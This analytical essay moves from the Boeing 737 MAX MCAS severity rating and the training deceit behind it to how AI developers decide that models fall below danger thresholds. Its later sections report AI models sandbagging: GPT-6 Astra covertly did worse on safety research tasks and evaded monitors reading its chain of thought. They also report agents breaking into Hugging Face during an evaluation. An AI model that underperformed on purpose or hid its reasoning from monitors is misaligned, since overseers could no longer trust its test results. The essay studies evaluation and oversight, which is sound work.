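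Unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors raised that second question in February 2017, a month before the certification. They said a planned FAA reorganization would cut its engineers' involvement in overseeing certification by 60 percent and rely more on audits afterwards. They argued that a company with a large financial incentive would not always make the right findings without a "second set of eyes", and that later audits were unlikely to catch an unsafe design. The unions had an interest in protecting jobs, but the inspector general had found in 2015 that FAA oversight of ODA often produced findings about minor matters such as paperwork errors.

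Delegating routine work seems defensible, given the numbers, but deciding what counts as routine is harder. MCAS was new to commercial aircraft and could move the stabilizer against the pilot's inputs, so under the FAA's own policy its staff should have examined it closely. The FAA, however, relied on Boeing's account of the risk to decide how closely to check Boeing's work. Boeing had described MCAS as a small addition to speed trim, so FAA staff thought it was one, and Boeing's "major" rating gave them no reason to think otherwise.

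## Whether Boeing understated the danger on purpose

The evidence that Boeing acted dishonestly is much stronger for its decision about pilot training than for the low severity rating it gave MCAS. Different people made these two decisions. A common account merges them, saying that Boeing rated the hazard low so that pilots would not need simulator training, which Boeing did want to avoid.

### Who made each decision

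Boeing's engineers chose the severity rating as part of showing that the aircraft met the safety rules. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group chose the training level, relying on what Boeing's technical pilots told it. In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge over what those pilots had said. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the company describes the FAA groups responsible for training and design safety as entirely separate, with different staff and reporting lines. Boeing had a similar division, in which one team supplied information about training and another dealt with the safety of the design.

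It seems that no rule required simulator training for a "hazardous" rating or ruled it out for a "major" one. The rating and the training decision were still connected, because a severity rating also affects crew procedures and training. If an engineer had rated a false activation in ordinary flight "hazardous", someone would probably have asked how pilots would practice for it.

But Boeing could have protected Level B training without a low rating. It could have rated the failure as more severe and made it much rarer by having MCAS compare both sensors. Pilots might then have had to learn a new alert and checklist, though perhaps without a simulator.

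The timing does not rule out the common account. Boeing signed its contract with Southwest in December 2011, so it already had a financial reason to avoid simulator training when it rated MCAS in 2012. But no released record appears to show anyone at Boeing choosing "major", or keeping it, to protect Level B. The closest is the 2013 record about what to call MCAS, which gives certification and training costs as reasons for playing down the system but does not mention the rating.

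Prosecutors investigated for about two years and would have had good reason to use a document showing that Boeing understated the danger on purpose. The statement of facts that Boeing accepted in 2021 never mentions the severity rating. Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and other victims' relatives later filed a much longer *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024), using records from civil lawsuits. Three of its paragraphs about Boeing's incentive to secure Level B pilot training are redacted, so the public may not have seen all the relevant evidence.

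### What the technical pilots told the FAA

The evidence about training is more direct and mostly concerns Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, and a colleague whom prosecutors did not name. Both knew how much Level B mattered. In November 2014 the colleague wrote to Forkner that "nothing can jepordize level b". A month later Forkner imagined being blamed for losing it, as the man "who cost Boeing tens of millions of dollars".

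In June 2015 Forkner and other Boeing employees told the Aircraft Evaluation Group that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, which was accurate at the time. On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of the system, the technical pilots asked the group to let them leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Forkner does not seem to have known about the redesign yet, although the timing looks damning. Prosecutors dated the conspiracy from November 2016, when they believed he learned of it. The victims' relatives wanted to date it from May 2013, the month of the meeting about MCAS's name.

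The group provisionally approved Level B in August 2016. Forkner told colleagues that the approval assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane". On 10 November, while discussing a possible change to another flight control, he warned that telling the regulators about a new difference "would be a huge threat" to the Level B decision.

Five days later Forkner was flying a 737 MAX simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He messaged his colleague that it was "running rampant in the sim" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them, and that they would have to update the manual's description of the speed trim system. At that point both men seem to have viewed this as an honest mistake that needed correcting.

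According to the Department of Justice, they did not correct it:

1. Shortly after the simulator session, an official from the Aircraft Evaluation Group asked Forkner how it had gone. He did not mention the change to MCAS.
2. Around the same time, a senior Boeing engineer confirmed to Forkner that MCAS could now activate outside wind-up turns.
3. On 17 November the group sent the technical pilots a draft of its report on 737 MAX training. Five days later Forkner proposed deleting a reference to MCAS because it was "outside normal operating envelope".
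4. On 17 January 2017 he reminded the group to delete MCAS, this time calling it "way outside the normal operating envelope".
5. In July 2017 the group published its report, which required Level B training and did not mention MCAS.

The two requests to delete MCAS may have a more innocent explanation. Even after the redesign, MCAS was supposed to act only at high angles of attack, which passenger flights rarely reach. A pilot who considered only what happens when the sensor works could have believed that MCAS would act only outside normal flight, whatever the speed.

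But Forkner had specifically told the group that MCAS activated only during a high-speed wind-up turn, and his own message shows he realized this was wrong. He could have corrected it in one sentence. After the Lion Air crash, his colleague told an official from the group that he had not previously known about the expansion, which is hard to reconcile with the chat.

These messages are evidence that two employees protected the training decision by withholding information about a change. They are much weaker evidence that either man thought MCAS was dangerous, and they contain nothing about how the engineers had rated it.

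### What Boeing admitted, and what it paid

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. Under the deferred prosecution agreement, it would put the case on hold for three years and then drop it if Boeing kept to the terms. Boeing admitted that its two technical pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS, and that the group had approved Level B on incomplete and inaccurate information. The company agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion:

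- $243.6 million as a criminal penalty
- $1.77 billion to compensate airlines for the grounding, less anything Boeing had already paid them
- $500 million to the families of the people who died, or about $1.4 million per victim

The penalty only took back what Boeing estimated it had saved by not having to provide full simulator training. It was the lowest amount in a range that went up to twice as much.

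The Justice Department found that the misconduct Boeing admitted was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. It also noted that other Boeing employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the expansion of MCAS. These findings are evidence against a company-wide plan to hide the redesign, although the FAA's certification engineers said the news never reached them.

The victims' relatives alleged in their *Victims' Families' Proffer of Facts* (2022) that Boeing's senior management was involved in deceiving the FAA. In a later court filing, Boeing (2024) objected that the allegations came from a congressional report, civil cases it had settled without admitting anything, and documents quoted out of context. This objection is fair in a criminal court, where prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. It has less force in working out what probably happened,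 since much of the material consists of Boeing's own emails.

Boeing accepted responsibility for the crashes because the design of MCAS had contributed to them, but it also said that the conspiracy charge concerned only what its employees had told the FAA about training. The government had concluded that it could not prove beyond a reasonable doubt that this offense caused either crash. In October 2022 the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, had ruled that the conspiracy directly harmed the victims' relatives. He was deciding whether they had legal rights as crime victims, which required them to show only that it had more likely than not done so.

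### The trial of Mark Forkner

A federal grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021 on two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four counts of wire fraud, according to FlightGlobal. The court dismissed the aircraft parts counts before the trial. On 23 March 2022 a jury acquitted him of the wire fraud counts. The jury took less than two hours, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*.

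Forkner did not testify. His lawyers told the jury that he was a scapegoat for Boeing and FAA officials who wanted to avoid blame, according to HeraldNet's *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. They also argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS. The November 2016 chat supports this second argument, because it shows him discovering the change by accident, but it does not explain why he did not tell the FAA afterwards.

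The jury could acquit Forkner despite Boeing's admission because the agreement did not bind him and jurors had to be sure that he meant to deceive. Boeing also had its own reasons to accept an account that blamed two technical pilots. Flying reported that one juror thought the case was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", and that Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges.

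So the verdict means that prosecutors did not prove intent. It does not mean that the FAA received accurate information.

### How the case against Boeing ended

In January 2024, two days before the deferred prosecution agreement's three-year term ended, a panel covering an unused door opening came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, as the relatives' lawyer recounted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). That May, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud.

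Boeing disagreed with the finding but offered to plead guilty rather than fight it. The deal would have doubled its fine and put it under an independent monitor for three years. Judge O'Connor rejected the deal on 5 December 2024, according to the case history in the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

In May 2025 the department instead chose a non-prosecution agreement, promising to drop the charge in return for $1.1 billion and further reforms. O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Fortune, 2025), but that he could not block a dismissal merely because he disagreed with the government about the public interest. The department had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it any further punishment.

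Some of the relatives appealed, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*. It held that the Justice Department had properly consulted them about the 2025 agreement, that the 2021 agreement no longer bound anyone, and that the court had no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest.

The relatives asked the full court to reconsider in April (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused, which left the dismissal in place. Curley (2026) reported the refusal in May in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*.

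Boeing admitted the facts of a crime but was not convicted, and the one employee who stood trial was acquitted. In more than five years of litigation, the criminal courts never had to decide whether Boeing's engineers had rated the hazard of MCAS honestly, because nobody had charged them with rating it dishonestly.

### What Boeing's executives knew after the first crash

Boeing may also have understated the danger after the Lion Air crash. The relatives' 2024 filing summarizes allegations by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what US companies tell investors. The commission alleged that by about 15 November 2018, senior executives, including chief executive Dennis Muilenburg, knew that an internal review board had identified an "airplane safety issue". The issue was the workload that a false MCAS activation put on the crew, and engineers were already redesigning the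 software to reduce it.

Early drafts of a press release Boeing was preparing at the time said that the aircraft was safe and that a software update was on the way. Muilenburg suggested removing the mention of the update. On 6 December he told CNBC that "the airplane is safe". Boeing and Muilenburg settled with the commission in 2022 without admitting or denying the allegations.

The relatives also quote an email from a shareholder lawsuit. After the FAA issued its emergency directive, Muilenburg warned Boeing's chief financial officer that the flight manual must not become "a compliance item that restricts near-term deliveries".

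An executive could honestly have believed, as the FAA did, that the directive made the aircraft safe enough to fly until the new software was ready. But leaving out the update gave the public a more reassuring picture than the executives had. All of this suggests that by November 2018 some people at Boeing no longer thought the original assessment of the crew's workload was good enough, but it doesn't show what the engineers believed in 2012 or 2016.

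### Maintenance, crews and the dispute over flight 302

The Fifth Circuit, summarizing the background to the case, attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. The accident investigators found other causes as well. KNKT concluded that a workshop had miscalibrated the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 during an earlier repair. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted at least three missed opportunities to catch the faulty sensor. Flight 610 would probably have landed safely if the mechanics in Denpasar had tested the sensor properly, or if the captain of the plane's previous flight had reported everything that went wrong.

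The crews' mistakes mattered too, but human limits explain some of them. The relatives' filing cites a 2016 University of North Dakota dissertation, which found that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event. The dissertation came too late to inform the 2012 rating, but it appeared before the crashes. If its estimate is roughly right, MCAS could activate two or three times before a crew was thinking clearly.

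Investigators disagree most about flight 302. The Ethiopian bureau's final report blamed the false sensor reading on electrical problems that dated from the aircraft's production. The NTSB replied that the evidence did not support this explanation, and suspected a bird strike instead. It also rejected the suggestion that MCAS alone had made the aircraft unrecoverable. It believed that a crew that followed the existing procedures could have recovered.

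Both sides had possible biases, since Ethiopia owns the airline and the NTSB represents the country that built the aircraft. However, the NTSB had publicly criticized Boeing's assumptions about pilots in 2019, so it was unlikely to be trying to clear the company. The NTSB's point about the crew seems fair, because the pilots left the engines near takeoff power and apparently reconnected the stabilizer motor.

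The other causes of the crashes do not make Boeing's severity rating for MCAS more accurate, since engineers are supposed to allow for birds, careless repairs and pilots' mistakes. These causes do make it somewhat less likely that Boeing understated the danger on purpose, because an engineer who expected good maintenance and good pilots could sincerely have thought a crash was very unlikely.

### Deceit, motivated reasoning or ordinary error

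The rating was deceitful only if someone at Boeing believed the failure was worse than "major" and called it "major" anyway. The best evidence for this is the 2012 simulator run that a Boeing test pilot judged "catastrophic". But Boeing's engineers repeated that result in six internal documents, and people who want to hide a finding do not usually record it repeatedly. Employees at the June 2016 meeting also wrote down why they thought false readings were acceptable. Their reasons were poor, but they seem to have believed them.

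Deceit would also have been a bad financial decision. Boeing put the cost of simulator training at $243.6 million, and by January 2020 the crisis had cost it nearly 80 times as much. This is a good argument against the idea that Boeing knew the aircraft would crash, but a weaker one against the idea that people had doubts and chose not to pursue them, since each could expect that nothing would go wrong.

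Ordinary engineering error explains the original rating quite well, since the NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA guidance. But error does not explain why Boeing left its hazard assessment out of date after the redesign, or why it never tested a false sensor reading together with all the alarms it would set off.

Motivated reasoning could explain this better. Boeing's employees may have sincerely believed the rating but not looked hard for reasons to doubt it, because a higher one would have caused delay, expense and awkward questions about training. When colleagues raised the slow simulator run, the single sensor and the repeated activations, they got the answer that required the least change each time. If these had been random mistakes, some should have made MCAS look more dangerous than it was.

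That pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators were looking for mistakes that led to two crashes, and overly severe ratings don't prompt inquiries. A better test would check, across many systems, whether Boeing gave lower ratings when a higher one threatened the schedule or the training goal. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Boeing probably understated the danger partly by mistake and partly on purpose. The 2012 rating looks like an ordinary error, and motivated reasoning probably helped keep it in place when Boeing redesigned MCAS. Deceit best explains what the technical pilots told the FAA from November 2016 on, though the jury that tried Forkner was not convinced.

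The deceit about training may still have helped protect the hazard rating. If the technical pilots had told the Aircraft Evaluation Group that MCAS now worked at low speeds, its officials would have had a reason to ask what a false activation would be like for an airline crew, because their job was to think about ordinary pilots. They might not have asked, or Boeing might have reassured them.

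## How AI developers decide that a model is below a danger threshold

Boeing rated MCAS on a scale that regulators and the aviation industry had developed over decades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind write their own scales, test their own models against them and decide what the results mean.

Developers also rewrite the scales often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. OpenAI's policy dates from April 2025, but the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced another revision.

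A company can reasonably revise its policy when the technology changes this fast, but doing so also lets it change what it has promised. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

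### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from the few hundred in the world.

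OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each type of danger. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

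Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" for severe harm. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels for some dangers. A model reaches the critical level in cybersecurity if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

OpenAI's threshold is easier to test, because an attack on a computer either works or fails, though people can still argue about what counts as "many" systems. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm would follow, so applying it requires estimates of how many attackers would use the model and how well defenders would respond, which cannot be measured by testing the model.

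Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the most numerical of the group. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and AI's own contribution is probably the cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, developers would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

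Most of the other thresholds use words such as "significantly" and "severe" rather than a numerical limit like aviation's one failure in 100,000 hours. Leaving out a number may be more honest, since nobody knows how to calculate the probability that a chatbot will help someone cause a pandemic. But two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results put a model over the threshold.

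### From test scores to a finding

Google DeepMind describes its procedure in the most detail:

1. Before a new frontier model first goes to outside users, staff run "early warning evaluations" to see how close it is to each level.
2. They try to give the model the software tools and computing time that a capable user might give it.
3. They compare the evidence with an "alert threshold", which should flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.
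4. If the model reaches the alert threshold, experts inside the company, and outside it "as needed", study how close it is to the critical level and what to do.
5. If they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level, the company may change the alert threshold.

The last step can be reasonable, because a test may turn out to be easier than its designers thought. It is also where a company in a hurry could most easily go wrong. If developers raise the threshold whenever a model reaches it, the threshold eventually stops giving any warning.

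A later version of a model gets a full assessment only if its abilities have grown in a way that could undermine the reasons for accepting the earlier one. Boeing applied similar logic when it decided that the redesigned MCAS did not need a new failure analysis. Google DeepMind at least checks for such growth after each round of further training.

Anthropic says that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its experts instead weigh the evidence and publish their reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. The company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. OpenAI staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and judges how much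 risk remains.

So none of the three companies treats a test score as decisive. This lets experts notice when a test has stopped being informative, but it also leaves them room to interpret ambiguous results in the way that causes the least trouble.

### Who signs and who else sees the evidence

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is also a source for the table. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards.

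| Developer | Who makes the final decision | What a crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards that depend on the threshold, such as filters on dangerous biology requests |
| OpenAI | The company's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
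| Google DeepMind | The "appropriate governance function" | For a critical level, a written safety case before release and tighter security for the weights |

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who make the final decision also run the business. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company, normally learn of a Risk Report's approval afterwards. They must approve it themselves only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on other developers' models posing similar risks.

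Google DeepMind does not name the people or committee behind its "governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, calls the new section on governance "thin" and says the company still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. That seems fair, because the section is one paragraph long.

Who does the testing also matters. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

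Google DeepMind treats a model that has not reached any of its capability levels as an acceptable risk for further development and release, because the model "should not possess the capabilities" to contribute much to severe harm. This is the simplest form of inability argument. Once a model reaches one of these levels, the company has to argue that its safeguards work, which is harder. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

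Anthropic requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions for themselves. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so if it wrongly finds that a model has not, it is no longer obliged to get an outside review.

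Anthropic has reduced this problem somewhat. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. A reviewing organization must have no financial interest in the company, and it receives the report with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic also shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. About once a year it commissions an outside check on whether it followed its procedures, but not on whether its conclusions were right.

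Google DeepMind "aims" to inform governments if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This aim does not cover models that the company finds to be below that level.

OpenAI has gone furthest in giving outside assessors on-site access. On 16 November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce were starting on-site work on its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already run a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies had not made METR leave out anything important to its conclusions.

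### Bringing out everything a model can do

The reliability of a finding that a model can't do a task depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most the model can do. A model that has the ability may still fail because it refuses, or because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time.

Refusals are the easiest problem to deal with. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, switched off the safeguards when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated networks. OpenAI tested a version with broader cyber access than ordinary customers get. The public version's refusals could have looked like inability.

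Developers have a harder time judging whether someone else would get more out of the model. Google DeepMind recognizes that other people may try much harder than its own testers, so it concludes that its tests should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doubts that anyone would put in significantly more effort than the company does. That is plausible, since its researchers use the models every day and want them to work.

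Many developers' policies do not address the problem. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that seven developers covered elicitation, while 12 covered accountability.

Elicitation also improves after release, as users find better methods and connect the model to new tools. A finding that a model is below a threshold may therefore be out of date within months if the margin was narrow. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to keep the margin wide enough that the finding can still hold.

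### Testing people who resemble the real users

For biological weapons, testers usually want to know how much a model would help a person make one, so they need human participants. The largest obstacle is that they cannot ask anyone to make a weapon. They have to use written questions or harmless tasks that require similar skills, and then judge how far the results apply to making a real one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is better evidence than a written exam because many things that go wrong at a laboratory bench don't come up in an exam.

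The trial's results may not apply to other models or other people. The models dated from mid-2025, so a developer could not rely on the trial to clear a much stronger model released in late 2026. The participants were novices, whereas Anthropic's lower threshold also covers people with some scientific training, who might make better use of good advice. On the other hand, the researchers gave participants a working laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build.

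A trial that finds "no significant difference" can also miss a real effect. Suppose half of the 153 people had AI help, and 10 percent would succeed without it. The help would have to raise the success rate to nearly 30 percent for a trial of this size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The trial would usually miss an increase from 10 to 15 percent, though that would mean 50 percent more successes among people attempting something dangerous.

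Anthropic's higher biology threshold is even harder to test this way. It concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, working to develop something that does not yet exist. It is hard to see how anyone could run a realistic trial of that, so the finding has to depend more on expert judgment.

Human test users matter less in cybersecurity, where a model can increasingly carry out the whole attack itself. This may be one reason it was easier to establish that a model had crossed a threshold there.

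### Models that behave differently in tests

An AI model may detect from a test's wording or surroundings that it is being tested, and may then perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Boeing could assume that MCAS would not do this in a simulator.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. It was also less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. OpenAI pointed out that most of this evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to hide.

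Two months later, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had, without such instructions, covertly done worse work on some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 percent when described as capabilities research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it.

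Those tests did not measure dangerous abilities, but a model with ethical doubts about safety research might well have doubts about helping to build a weapon, even in a test. The gap could change a finding. If a developer had set its threshold at 12 percent, the model would have crossed it at 16 percent but appeared safely below it at 10 percent.

The problem may be getting worse. OpenAI reported in the system card for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). A model that recognizes a test could still do its best, but it would need this ability to underperform only during evaluations.

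Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot give guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

Showing that a model is below a danger threshold is harder than showing that it has crossed one. When a model has crossed the threshold, its developer can usually point to something it did, such as writing a working attack, which it could not have faked. To claim that the model is below the threshold, the developer must explain why the absence of such a result is evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a model can deliberately underperform on tests.

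### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a confirmed crossing

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards to keep it from helping people make weapons, although the company had not established that the model needed them. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company said it had clearly ruled out the risk for earlier models but could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4.

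An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to use the lower standard of protection only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that might have crossed a threshold did not meet this condition, so Anthropic had to use the higher standard even if it had not proved that the model had crossed.

This seems a good rule, but it worked in fairly easy conditions, because Anthropic had the stronger safeguards ready and could release the model with them. A company would find it harder to concede that its model had reached a threshold if it had no suitable safeguards and would have to hold the model back.

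By September 2026 the lower biology threshold was no longer much disputed. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic treated this later model as having reached it.

### GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI's first Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical in cybersecurity. It had reached this view the previous night, after a few days of test results. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent.

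The final assessment took until 1 September. OpenAI describes several kinds of evidence:

- Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks.
- Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
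- In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer behind it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's access to full control.

The threshold refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, and these examples cover only a few. OpenAI took the cautious approach of treating the results as a sign of what Astra could do elsewhere, though it could have asked for more evidence before conceding.

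Because of the concession, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, partly because of a separate incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

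OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that it had rated the model Critical and less than four weeks after first raising the possibility of that rating. OpenAI could still release a model rated Critical if it judged its own safeguards sufficient, and it judged that they were.

In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12, so OpenAI also relies on separate filters, restricted access and monitoring. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

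Three months after the rating, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute considered the results consistent with OpenAI's rating.

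The simulation was in some ways easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. GPT-5.6 Sol still never succeeded on it. That gives some support to OpenAI's earlier decision to rate Sol as High instead of Critical, which was based on finding that Sol lacked the capabilities for a Critical rating. But such findings can quickly become outdated. The first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network did so in April 2026, and by December two models could reliably beat its hardest one.

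### Claude Mythos 5.2: below the higher biology threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

His doubt is a serious one. If models improve gradually, a developer can see them approaching a threshold and prepare. But if a new model can suddenly do the work of a world-leading specialist, the developer gets no warning from earlier models' results, and the test must detect the ability the first time it appears. Such a test needs to be realistic, and realistic tests are hard to design for new weapons.

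Anthropic may have had less reason to skew this finding than outsiders would suppose. Under its policy, it already has safeguards in place for the lower threshold. If a model crosses the higher one, the company has committed to applying protections at least as strong to more types of use and to helping policymakers prepare for the most worrying threats. It recommends a much higher standard for the industry as a whole, one that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get past, but it has not promised to meet that standard alone.

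It is easier for a developer to be honest about whether a model has crossed a threshold if the consequences of crossing it are modest. But modest consequences also mean that a finding of "crossed" would add less protection than the seriousness of the threshold suggests. The safeguards for the lower threshold still apply to Mythos 5.2, so people would have some protection even if Anthropic were wrong to place it below the higher one.

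### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

Anthropic has let METR examine several of its risk assessments. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR read an unredacted copy of the report. It found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

METR (2026) then reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make to its report. An outside review is more useful if the company can still revise its case in response.

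The most informative review came later, in October 2026, and dealt with Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covered the company's models up to mid-July. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the 186-page report covers the dangers of misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the part on misalignment, the danger that a model would pursue goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in February and raised it to "low" in August, although it thought the evidence could still support the lower rating.

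METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But it based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well.

This makes the agreement less reassuring than it sounds. If the risk is low because the models cannot yet do great damage, it will rise as they improve, unless the safeguards and training improve too. Under its policy, Anthropic can make an argument of this kind while the danger is merely plausible, but is expected to provide more evidence once the danger becomes harder to rule out.

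METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR seems to have thought that the report's conclusion was probably true but that Anthropic had not shown it.

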